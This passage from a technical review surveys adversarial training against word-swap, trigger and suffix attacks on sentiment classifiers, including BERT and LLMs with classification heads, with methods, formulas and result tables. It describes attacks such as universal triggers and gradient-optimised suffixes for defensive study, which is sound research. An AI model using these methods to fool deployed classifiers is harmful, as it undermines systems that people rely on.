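averaged over the training data, where $L$ is the error for a text and its label, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $A(\theta, x, y)$ is the altered text that the attack finds against the current model. They set $\alpha$ to 1, which gives errors on clean and altered texts equal weight.

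The difficulty is the time that the attacks take. TextFooler's ranking by deletion takes hundreds of runs of the model for a long review. A2T instead ranks all the words at once, by the size of the gradient of the error with respect to each word's vector:

$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1.$$

It also checks sentence similarity with a smaller model that needs a tenth of the memory. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. At these rates, generating the 4,000 examples for one epoch on IMDB would take almost 7 hours instead of 19, and failed attempts would add to both times.

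On IMDB, the success rate of A2T's own attack against BERT fell from 42.9% to 12.7%, and clean accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.5%. The undefended rate is low because the attack has strict similarity limits. Attacking more than 20% of the reviews per epoch brought no further gain. Yoo and Qi did not compare A2T with a single round of augmentation using the same attack, so their results don't show whether repeating the attack is worth the extra computation.

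Some of the improvement comes from more varied training text. Augmenting the training data with reviews translated into German and back, rather than with adversarial examples, lowered the attack success rate on IMDB from 42.9% to 33.1%. SSMBA, another general augmentation method, lowered it to 29.5% but brought no benefit on the much smaller MR dataset.

### Training the attacker alongside the classifier

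Xu and colleagues replace the search for word swaps with a neural network that writes the altered reviews. This generator learns to reproduce each review in a form that a fixed copy of the classifier mislabels. A second copy of the classifier trains on the original and generated reviews, all with the original labels, and becomes the defended model. Training alternates between one step for the generator and two for the second classifier.

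Choosing a word is a discrete step, so the generator would get no gradient from the classifier's error. Xu and colleagues therefore have the generator output probabilities over the whole vocabulary, with almost all the weight on one word, and give the classifier the average of the word vectors weighted by those probabilities.

The second problem is that the generator can most easily change the predicted sentiment by changing the actual sentiment. Two annotators agreed with the original label for only 12% of the texts from an early version of the generator, and could not judge most of the rest. Xu and colleagues then had the generator aim for a prediction of 60% for the wrong label and 40% for the right one, and gave it word vectors that separate words with opposite meanings. Agreement rose to 64%. They used this version to produce the extra training data for the defended classifier, so a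 good part of that data still had no clear sentiment, or had a sentiment that did not match its label.

The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of the resulting LSTM with that of two versions retrained on ready-made adversarial examples. HotFlip is a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose its swaps. TYC, named after its three inventors, swaps in near neighbours and mostly produces gibberish.

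| Attack | Undefended | Trained with the generator | Retrained on TextFooler texts | Retrained on HotFlip texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| Generator | 74.0 | 90.0 | 86.3 | 83.2 |
| HotFlip | 75.3 | 97.1 | 80.1 | 61.2 |
| TextFooler | 73.6 | 76.5 | 74.5 | 66.4 |
| TYC | 75.3 | 76.0 | 73.1 | 69.5 |

Training with the generator recovered 70% of the accuracy lost to the generator and all of the accuracy lost to HotFlip, but only about 12% of the accuracy lost to TextFooler. The HotFlip result seems to overstate the classifier's robustness. TextFooler, which needs only the classifier's scores, still succeeded almost as often as before, so the training may have made the gradients less useful to HotFlip without removing many of the harmful swaps.

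Xu and colleagues also kept all of these attacks fairly mild, tuning them to leave the undefended model at roughly 75% accuracy so that the altered reviews would stay readable. The recovered shares could be quite different against full-strength attacks.

### Protection against other attacks

A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so it matters whether retraining against one attack helps against others. Yoo and Qi tested this in the most detail. They retrained BERT with A2T and then ran four other attacks against it. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, before and after retraining.

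| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T's own attack | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 |
| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 |

Because clean accuracy barely changed, the share of lost accuracy that retraining recovered is roughly the relative fall in the attack's success rate. On IMDB, that share is 70% for A2T's own attack, 62% for PSO and around 20% for the other three. On the short MR sentences, it is 37% for A2T's own attack, 10% for PSO and 1% or 2% for the rest. On Yelp, TextFooler succeeded slightly more often against the retrained model than against the original.

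The similarity between two attacks poorly predicts how well retraining on one protects against the other. A2T and TextFooler both take their substitutes from word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together, while PSO uses HowNet, a hand-built dictionary of word meanings. Yet retraining on A2T examples protects far better against PSO than against TextFooler, possibly because TextFooler works within looser limits than A2T and can make kinds of swaps that were absent from the retraining examples.

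Retraining looks far more effective against a fixed set of adversarial examples than against new attacks on the retrained model. The retrained BERT correctly labelled 94.0% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the undefended BERT, but when TextFooler attacked the retrained model directly, it succeeded 66.0% of the time.

Retraining on poor adversarial examples can make a model weaker. After Xu and colleagues retrained an LSTM on texts generated by HotFlip, its accuracy under HotFlip attacks fell by 14 points, and it also became more vulnerable to TextFooler and TYC. In one complaint, HotFlip had changed "hard to deal with" to "ginko to deal with". Xu and colleagues suspect that such texts mainly add noise.

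Yoo and Qi got a similar result when they used a BERT model to propose the substitutes, as BAE does. After retraining on these examples, TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose from 55.9% to 67.7%, and clean accuracy fell on all three review datasets. A word that fits the sentence can easily reverse the sentence's meaning, and retraining then trains the classifier on a wrong label. This explanation agrees with the human judgements of BAE's texts in the previous section.

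These comparisons cover only attacks that change words, so they don't show whether a model retrained on synonyms also handles misspellings better.

### Universal triggers

Some attacks use the same words for every review. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, introduced short phrases that push a model towards a chosen label when an attacker puts them in front of almost any text. One such phrase, "zoning tapping fiennes", makes a sentiment classifier label positive reviews as negative. Retraining ought to work better against these phrases than against word swaps throughout a review, because there are far fewer possible three-word phrases at a known position than possible combinations of swaps.

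Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, tested retraining on SST sentences. They searched for a trigger that turns negative predictions positive, put the triggers found so far in front of training sentences, retrained the model and searched again, for 100 rounds. Accuracy under attack rose from 3.0% to 48.8%, which recovered about 58% of the accuracy lost to the attack, and clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 83.9%. (The abstract gives the rise under attack as 12% to 48%, but the 12% seems to come from a different experiment in the paper.) These results came from training on the altered sentences alone. Oddly, when the originals stayed in the training set, accuracy under attack reached only 32.9%.

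The paper appeared in 2026, but its experiments are probably about five years older. The paper cites nothing later than 2021 and uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to measure how natural a trigger sounds. The results are therefore weak evidence about current models.

The model may also be less robust than these results suggest. The test covers only attacks on negative reviews, and a model biased towards "negative" would resist those even if it were no better at recognising sentiment. The paper defines accuracy over reviews with the label under attack, so the clean accuracy may not reveal this bias either. Since the triggers always come first, the model may also have learned to give less weight to the opening words, which would not help if an attacker put the phrase at the end.

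The triggers are questionable as adversarial examples. Arockiaraj and colleagues designed theirs to read naturally, and one is "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Many people would no longer call a review positive if it opened with that phrase.

### Retraining on softened labels

Defensive distillation, a method from image recognition, retrains on the original texts but changes the labels. A first network learns the task as usual and then assigns each training text a probability for every label. A second network of the same size trains on these soft labels. The hope is that it will react less sharply to small changes in its input. The probabilities come from

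$$y_i = \frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}},$$

where $l_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the raw scores are 4 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". At the normal temperature of 1, the review is 98% positive, while at a temperature of 20 it is only 55% positive. The second network trains at the high temperature and goes back to 1 for use.

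Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, tried this with a CNN on 4,000 Amazon film reviews. Their attack uses gradients to find the most influential words, then deletes or replaces them, or inserts others. In one complaint about a DVD, changing only "is" to "excels" turned the label from bad to good.

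Distillation reduced the attack's success rate only slightly, from 98.4% to between 96.1% and 97.4% across four temperatures from 10 to 40. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell more, from 88.5% to between 78.0% and 82.5%. The median number of changes the attacker needed per review rose from three to four.

Soll and colleagues think that distillation mainly hides the gradient from the attacker. This can stop image attacks that add the gradient directly to the picture. Their text attack uses the gradient only to decide which words to try first, and a distorted gradient is good enough for that.

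They also tested the distilled networks on a fixed set of reviews altered to fool the undistilled network. These reviews fooled the distilled networks 20% to 25% of the time, but they also fooled a newly trained undistilled network only 25% of the time.

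## Adversarial training on word vectors

Adversarial training on word vectors leaves the text unchanged. At each training step, it shifts the vectors in a direction that increases the model's error and trains the model to give the shifted vectors the original label. The gradient of the error shows directly which shift does the most harm, so this is quicker than searching for harmful word swaps, which takes hours per epoch even with A2T's faster attack.

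### The objective

The training solves a minimisation problem that has a maximisation problem inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

- $x$ is a training text, $y$ is its label, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the training data $\mathcal{D}$.
- $X$ is the table of word vectors for $x$, with one row per word.
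- $\delta$ is the perturbation, a table of the same size that the method adds to $X$ number by number.
- $\|\delta\|$ is the length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and $\epsilon$ is the greatest length that the method allows.
- $f_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ is its error, which is large when the classifier gives the true label a low probability.

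The inner maximum is the error under the most harmful perturbation within the limit. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed vectors. Each update changes the parameters, so the method has to search for a text's worst perturbation again each time it trains on that text.

### Projected gradient ascent

No formula gives the exact maximum for a neural network. Most methods approximate it with projected gradient ascent, which the literature usually calls projected gradient descent, or PGD:

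1. Start from a perturbation $\delta_0$ that is zero or small and random.
2. Run the model on $X+\delta_t$ and compute $g_t$, the gradient of the error with respect to the perturbation.
3. Scale the gradient to length 1 and move the perturbation by a fixed step size $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. If the perturbation is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it back to length $\epsilon$. This is the projection.
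5. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the model's parameters on the perturbed vectors, with the original label.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, one round is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right).$$

An invented review consists of the single word "terrible", whose vector has only two numbers, $(-0.6, -0.1)$. The classifier computes the score $s = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ and gives "positive" the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The score for "terrible" is $-2.2$, so the probability of "positive" is about 10%. The true label is "negative", so the error grows fastest in the direction $(3, 4)$, or $(0.6, 0.8)$ when scaled to length 1. With a step size of 0.2 and a limit of 0.5, PGD proceeds as follows.

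| Round | Perturbation | Length | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.2 | 23% |
| 2 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 | 45% |
| 3, before projection | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.6 | 69% |
| 3, after projection | (0.30, 0.40) | 0.5 | 57% |

The perturbed vector is $(-0.3, 0.3)$, and the classifier now labels it positive. The training step then adjusts the weights 3 and 4 so that the classifier scores this vector as more negative. In this example, every round moves the vector in the same direction because the score is a weighted sum. In a real network, the gradient changes from point to point, which is the reason for taking several small steps.

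### Vectors that belong to no word

The vector $(-0.3, 0.3)$ is probably not the vector of any word. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of words occupies only tens of thousands of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so a shifted vector nearly always falls between them. An attacker could not submit such a vector as text, and the same is true of the blended vectors in MixADA. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) therefore stated in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* that their version of the method was not meant as a defence.

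Training on such vectors may still protect against real swaps. Suppose that "horrific" has the vector $(-0.2, 0.2)$, which is 0.5 away from "terrible". The classifier above considers it 55% positive, so swapping one word for the other flips the label. A classifier that labels every point within 0.5 of "terrible" as negative must also label "horrific" as negative, although nobody told it that the two words are synonyms. The defender thus needs no guess about which synonyms the attacker will use. (Other methods confine the perturbation to the vectors of known synonyms.)

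This argument works only if the limit $\epsilon$ is large enough. With a limit of 0.3, the perturbations used in training would never reach the vector for "horrific". The limit also applies to the whole text. If a perturbation of length 1 spreads evenly over a 200-word review, each word's vector moves by only $1/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.07, whereas a word swap moves a few vectors a long way.

A very large limit causes a different problem, since words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors. In the undefended model of Miyato and colleagues, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good". A region around "good" that covers its synonyms could also contain "bad", and training would then teach the model to give both words the same label.

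### Better accuracy on ordinary reviews

Miyato and colleagues wanted higher clean accuracy. They trained an LSTM on IMDB and took a single step of full length instead of several small ones:

$$\delta = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad g = \nabla_X \log p(y \mid X).$$

Here $p(y \mid X)$ is the probability that the model gives to the true label. The minus sign makes the step lower that probability. Training minimised the sum of the model's errors on the original and perturbed vectors. Because the model could have learned very large word vectors, which would make a perturbation of fixed length have little effect, the researchers rescaled all the vectors to a standard size.

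| Training | Error rate on IMDB |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.39% |
| Random perturbations | 7.20% |
| Adversarial perturbations | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial perturbations, with unlabelled reviews | 5.91% |

The drop in error rate from 7.39% to 6.21% means about 295 fewer mistakes on the 25,000 test reviews. Virtual adversarial training uses the perturbation that most changes the model's own prediction. This doesn't require the true label, so the model can also learn from the 50,000 unlabelled reviews in IMDB. Random perturbations with the same extra reviews gave an error rate of 6.78%.

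Random perturbations have less effect because they rarely point in a harmful direction. The average review in this experiment had 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers, or about 61,000 numbers per review. A random perturbation in that many dimensions typically has only about $1/\sqrt{61{,}000}$, or 0.4%, of its length along the gradient.

The benefit was less dependable on short texts. On MR, a dataset of single sentences, adversarial training lowered the error rate from 17.9% to 16.8%, but virtual adversarial training alone raised it to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the unlabelled reviews outweighed the few short labelled sentences, so training favoured stable predictions over correct ones.

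The training also moved the vectors for "good" and "bad" further apart. "Bad" dropped from third to 19th among the nearest neighbours of "good", and "good" dropped from fourth to 36th among those of "bad". This should make a sentiment classifier harder to fool, but Miyato and colleagues didn't attack the classifier with altered texts, so their results don't show whether it did.

*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) proposes pointing the perturbations towards the vectors of real words. This barely changed clean accuracy. The error rate on IMDB was 6.08%, compared with 6.12% for a rerun of the older method, a difference of ten reviews. Karimi and colleagues later applied adversarial training on word vectors to aspect-level sentiment, where a BERT model judges the opinion on a single feature, such as a restaurant's service. They also aimed to improve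 accuracy on ordinary reviews.

### FreeLB

PGD takes a lot of computation for models the size of BERT. Ordinary training runs the model forwards and backwards once for each batch of texts. Training with $K$ steps of PGD does this $K$ times to find the perturbation and once more to update the model's parameters, and the update uses only the final perturbation.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, make use of the other passes too. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the perturbation can also compute the gradient for the parameters at almost no extra cost. FreeLB saves this second gradient at every step and updates the parameters once at the end with the average:

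$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big).$$

In the invented example, FreeLB with three steps would train on "terrible" with perturbations of length 0, 0.2 and 0.4, whereas PGD would train only with the perturbation of length 0.5. FreeLB is short for "free large-batch", because its effect resembles training on a batch $K$ times as large. It still takes $K$ passes per batch, but the extra training examples require no further passes.

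The gain in clean accuracy on sentiment was tiny. On SST-2, a large RoBERTa model's median accuracy over five runs rose from 96.6% to 96.8%, and the smaller standard BERT's accuracy rose from 93.5% to 93.6%. BERT's average score over a collection of language tasks improved more, from 78.3 to 79.4.

Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only to changes in word vectors. They ran 2,000 steps of PGD on the vectors of each text and recorded how much the error rose. On a paraphrase-detection task, the median rise was 0.0102 for ordinary training, 0.0057 for PGD training and 0.0036 for FreeLB. They call an adversary that changes vectors "strictly stronger" than one that changes text, because it can make changes that no text can produce. That is true only if the limit on the perturbation is large enough to include the word swaps an attacker would make, and Zhu and colleagues kept the perturbations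 small.

### Removing the limit

Li and colleagues suspected that the limit was what made these methods weak defences. Their version, FreeLB++, leaves out the projection. The perturbation still can't grow without bound, because each step adds a vector of length $\alpha$, and the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths:

$$\|\delta_{t+1}\| \le \|\delta_t\| + \alpha\left\|\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right\| = \|\delta_t\| + \alpha.$$

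Applying this to every step, starting from $\delta_0 = 0$, gives

$$\|\delta_t\| \le t\alpha.$$

Without the projection, the perturbation can therefore be no longer than the number of steps times the step size, plus the length of any starting perturbation, so the number of steps limits how far the search can go. In the invented example, three steps of 0.2 reached 0.6 because they all went in the same direction. In a real network, the gradient turns along the way, so the perturbation usually ends up shorter than this bound.

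Li and colleagues used AG News, a collection of news stories on four topics, to test the effect of the limit, so these results don't concern sentiment. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent without an attack and under two attacks.

| Limit $\epsilon$ | PGD: no attack | PGD: TextFooler | PGD: BERT-Attack | FreeLB: no attack | FreeLB: TextFooler | FreeLB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
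| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| None | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

The last two rows are identical, presumably because the perturbations never reached a length of 1, so the projection never shortened them. For PGD, loosening the limit from 0.01 to 0.1 doubled accuracy under TextFooler without lowering clean accuracy. A looser limit also made FreeLB much more accurate under TextFooler, but did not improve its accuracy under BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues' summary that clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both rise with $\epsilon$ is too simple.

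They then varied the number of steps with no limit in place. Clean accuracy was highest with 5 steps for both methods. Accuracy under attack peaked at 10 steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB++, then declined. They attribute this to too few steps exploring too small a region and too many producing vectors that no longer resemble the original text.

In the main comparison on AG News, FreeLB++ had an accuracy of 51.5% under TextFooler, compared with 31.6% for the original FreeLB and 19.1% for an undefended BERT. FreeLB++ recovered 43% of the accuracy that BERT lost under attack, and FreeLB recovered 17%. Under BERT-Attack, FreeLB++ scored 41.8% and FreeLB 43.9%, a gap within the sampling error for 1,000 texts. On IMDB, FreeLB++ also had the highest accuracy under TextFooler of all the defences compared.

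The best number of steps may well be lower for sentiment than for news topics. The vectors for "good" and "bad" are close together, but few pairs of words that close point to different news topics. A large perturbation is therefore more likely to reach a word that should change the label in sentiment analysis. Li and colleagues settled on fewer steps for IMDB, apparently 10 instead of 30, although they give no reason beyond tuning on a separate set of texts. Even with 10 steps, training takes about ten times as much computation as usual.

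### One step instead of many

The fast variants reduce this computation by going back to a single step. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2024) first checked how much the extra steps change by comparing the signs of the numbers in single-step and multi-step perturbations for 1,000 IMDB reviews. The signs agreed in over 90% of positions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Perturbations of the same review in successive epochs also had matching signs in 77% to 97% of positions.

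Their method, FAT, uses both findings. It takes one step of length 0.2, starting from a small perturbation whose size is random but whose signs come from the previous epoch. Each text needs two backward passes per epoch, one for the perturbation and one for the parameters, while PGD with five steps needs six. FAT can therefore train for 30 epochs in the time that PGD takes for 10. That is still around 20 hours for BERT on IMDB with one graphics card, since PGD needed about two hours per epoch.

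The table gives BERT's accuracy on IMDB in per cent.

| Training | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 24.5 | 20.3 | 48.7 |
| PGD, 10 epochs | 95.0 | 26.3 | 21.3 | 52.3 |
| FAT with a fully random start, 30 epochs | 94.9 | 67.3 | 49.8 | 70.4 |
| FAT, 30 epochs | 95.0 | 70.8 | 55.1 | 75.0 |

On these figures, FAT recovered 66% of the accuracy lost to TextFooler, 47% of that lost to BERT-Attack and 57% of that lost to TextBugger, without losing any clean accuracy. PGD recovered 1% to 8%. The result for TextBugger, which also misspells words, suggests that FAT helps against more than synonym substitution.

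However, Yang and colleagues copied the results for ordinary training and PGD from an earlier paper, so the models may have faced different test reviews and slightly different attacks. They also report no PGD model trained for 30 epochs. Some of FAT's lead may come from longer training, since it is hard to see why a rough version of PGD would otherwise beat the full version by over 40 points.

A white-box attack gives firmer evidence, because Yang and colleagues seem to have run it against all the models themselves. The attack reduced accuracy on IMDB to 0.4% for the ordinary BERT and 46.8% for the FAT model, so FAT recovered about 49% of the loss. But a model trained with Flooding-X, which uses no perturbations, kept 40.0%. Flooding-X only stops the training error from falling to zero, which keeps the model from fitting the training reviews too closely. Much of FAT's protection might therefore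 be available without adversarial training.

FAT's accuracy under TextFooler was highest at a perturbation length of 0.2 and fell considerably as the length grew to 1. Its clean accuracy stayed almost constant up to 0.4 and then fell too.

Reusing old perturbations can shorten training further. When FAT computed new ones only every second epoch, training took three quarters of the time and accuracy under TextFooler fell from 70.8% to 68.8%. With new ones every third epoch, training took two thirds of the time and accuracy fell to 64.0%. Accuracy under BERT-Attack fell more, from 55.1% to 43.1%.

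Another option is to speed up the text attack itself. In *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) use gradients to choose synonym swaps about 20 times faster than earlier attacks, and train the model on the resulting texts.

### Large language models with a classification head

A large language model normally ends in a layer that scores every possible next word. Researchers can replace this layer with a small one, called a classification head, that scores only the labels, and then train the model on labelled reviews. This produces a sentiment classifier like BERT, but often much larger.

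Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, did this with Pythia classifiers of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 classifiers of 0.5 to 14 billion. On IMDB, clean accuracy was at least 86.1% for the smallest Pythia model, at least 95.5% for the largest, and at least 95% for both the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

Their attacks leave the review intact and add a short, mostly meaningless string at the end. The strongest one uses the model's gradients to choose ten tokens (words or pieces of words). A reader would find the ending odd but would still judge the review's sentiment the same way, so these texts count as adversarial examples. They are much easier to spot than a careful synonym swap.

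Without any defence, larger Pythia models were far more robust on IMDB than smaller ones. The attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% against the largest. Size helped much less reliably on other tasks. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Even the IMDB result may not carry over to other models. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the same type of attack on IMDB with the same number of added tokens and search rounds. It succeeded 97% of the time against both an undefended Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and a Pythia model with 1.4 billion, and 99% of the time against a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion. The two studies differ in their test reviews and other details, but it is unclear what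 caused such a large gap between their results.

Howe and colleagues apply adversarial training to real texts rather than vectors. In each round, they attack 200 training texts with the current model and add the results to a pool. They then train the model on 1,000 texts, drawing up to 800 from the pool and favouring recent examples and those with a high error. The attack gets stronger each round.

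Five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher.

The protection depended on where the attacker inserted the string. On spam detection, large models trained against strings at the end of the text also resisted strings inserted 90% of the way through, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. Howe and colleagues report a similar pattern for the other tasks, including IMDB.

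They also compared the computation needed for attack and defence. When a defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. Attackers therefore had the advantage at every model size in the study, but it shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually get ahead if the trend continues.

### Training a small correction

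Searching for harmful strings takes most of the computation in this kind of training, so perturbing vectors instead is attractive here, as it is with BERT. He and colleagues compare several ways of doing this on IMDB. One method perturbs the word vectors with PGD. Latent adversarial training instead perturbs the vectors inside the network, for instance after the fourth layer, where each token's vector already reflects its context.

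Their own method also perturbs these inner vectors, but it freezes the language model and trains only a small correction to one layer:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}\big(Wh + b - Rh\big).$$

Here $h$ is the vector of one token. The matrix $R$ picks out 64 directions, and $Rh$ gives the part of $h$ along them. The correction replaces that part with $Wh + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned in training, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. For the Llama model, this requires training about half a million numbers instead of 8 billion.

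To save further computation, He and colleagues search for the perturbations on a copy of the model without the least important 25% of the units in certain layers. They judge a unit's importance by how active it is and how strongly it affects the error.

The table shows the results on IMDB. "Random strings" are the best of up to 500 random endings, and "optimised strings" come from the gradient-based attack. Compute is measured in trillions of arithmetic operations per training step.

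| Model | Adversarial training on | Clean accuracy | Success of random strings | Success of optimised strings | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | nothing | 98% | 93% | 97% | – |
| | attacked texts | 100% | 8% | 58% | 3,750 |
| | word vectors | 98% | 1% | 8% | 185 |
| | inner vectors, full model | 95% | 0% | 2% | 167 |
| | inner vectors, small correction | 98% | 5% | 15% | 140 |
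| Qwen2.5, 3B | nothing | 100% | 98% | 99% | – |
| | attacked texts | 96% | 7% | 35% | 331 |
| | word vectors | 97% | 3% | 35% | 76 |
| | inner vectors, full model | 95% | 6% | 10% | 66 |
| | inner vectors, small correction | 98% | 38% | 26% | 39 |
| Pythia, 1.4B | nothing | 97% | 73% | 97% | – |
| | attacked texts | 100% | 5% | 19% | 162 |
| | word vectors | 98% | 4% | 19% | 32 |
| | inner vectors, full model | 96% | 1% | 14% | 29 |
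| | inner vectors, small correction | 94% | 14% | 33% | 20 |

Training the full model on inner vectors recovered about 95% of the accuracy lost to optimised strings for Llama, and 85% for Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The small correction recovered 85% for Llama, 72% for Qwen2.5 and 64% for Pythia. It used an average of 29.6% less computation per step than training the full model on inner vectors, and 57% to 74% less peak memory. The memory saving probably matters more in practice, because memory use determines whether a developer can train a model on the available hardware.

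These percentages are based on only 100 attacked reviews per model, so the difference between 8% and 15% for Llama could be due to chance. The clean accuracies seem to come from equally few reviews. The undefended Qwen2.5 model scores 100% in this comparison but 96.5% on more than 22,000 validation reviews. The reviews used for training on attacked texts also came from the same small set as the test reviews, which may make that method look better than it is.

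The small correction also fits the attack closely, since it covers the last 20 tokens and the attacker adds 10 tokens at the end. In a version for Pythia without the reduced copy, optimised strings succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token, compared with 26% when it covered all 20. The attack computed its gradients through the correction, so it adapted to the defence rather than using a fixed set of strings. But He and colleagues did not test attackers who deliberately exploit the correction's position, and they leave attacks with more computation to later work.

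Neither study tested synonym swaps or misspellings against these large classifiers. Short texts may also be harder to defend with perturbed vectors. On a password-checking task with inputs of 12 to 20 tokens, optimised strings fooled the Pythia model 88% of the time after full training on inner vectors, and 52% of the time with the small correction. Training on attacked texts reduced the rate to 4%. He and colleagues attribute the high rates after vector training to the length of the added string, which is nearly as long as the input. The same could happen with the single-sentence reviews of SST-2 and MR.

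## Training over sets of synonyms, and proofs of robustness

A ball around a word vector extends equally far in every direction, so most of it is probably far from any synonym. Later methods instead start from a list of each word's synonyms and train on the region their vectors span. But the defender then has to guess which words the attacker will treat as synonyms.

### The region between synonyms

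Let $w_1, \dots, w_m$ be a word and its synonyms, and let $v(w_j)$ be their vectors. The region consists of all weighted averages of these vectors:

$$\Big\{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \beta_j\, v(w_j) \;:\; \beta_j \ge 0,\ \sum_{j=1}^{m} \beta_j = 1\Big\}.$$

The region is the convex hull of the vectors for a word and its synonyms. For a word with one synonym, it is the line segment between the two vectors, and with two synonyms it is usually a triangle. Each word in a review can move anywhere within its own region, however long the review is. The synonyms usually come from Alzantot and colleagues' attack.

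Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (DNE), pick random points in this region. DNE draws the weights $\beta_j$ from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are non-negative and add up to 1. One setting of the distribution controls how evenly it spreads the weight. At one extreme, a single word gets all the weight, as in a real swap, and at the other, the result is the average of all the synonyms. From each random point, DNE takes several gradient steps on the weights to raise the model's error, and trains the model on all the points along the way.

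DNE also has to work without access to the reviewer's original words. If an attacker has replaced "terrible" with "horrific", DNE samples among the synonyms of "horrific" at test time, and some of these may not be synonyms of "terrible". During training, the region therefore includes synonyms of synonyms, with less than half the weight of direct synonyms. At test time, DNE classifies 16 random versions of the review and averages the predictions, giving more weight to confident ones.

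On IMDB, the genetic attack reduced an undefended LSTM's accuracy from 89.8% to 0.0%. With DNE, accuracy was 88.2% on clean text and 77.2% under attack. Swapping in random real synonyms during training and testing, without blending or gradient steps, gave an accuracy of only 8.1% under attack. In a further test on IMDB, leaving out the synonyms of synonyms lowered accuracy under this attack by 45 percentage points, and leaving out the gradient steps lowered it by 35. However, the attack relied on scores that varied randomly, so DNE may be less robust than these results suggest.

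Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, search the region for the worst point instead of starting from random ones. Their method, ASCC, writes the weights as

$$\beta_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}},$$

where the $u_j$ can be any numbers. Gradient steps can then change the $u_j$ freely without ever leaving the region, so the method needs no projection. The search looks for the point where the model's prediction differs most from its prediction for the original review, but pays a penalty for spreading the weight over several words:

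$$H = -\sum_j \beta_j \log \beta_j.$$

The entropy is zero when one word has all the weight, so penalising it pushes the search towards real words. A CNN trained with ASCC scored 75.7% under PWWS with the penalty and 61.6% without it.

The table compares training regions for an LSTM on IMDB, with results in per cent. The box is the smallest that contains all the synonyms' vectors.

| Training region | No attack | Genetic attack | PWWS | Share recovered, genetic attack |
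|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | – |
| Ball around each word | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 | 22% |
| Box around the synonyms | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 | 73% |
| Convex hull (ASCC) | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 | 89% |

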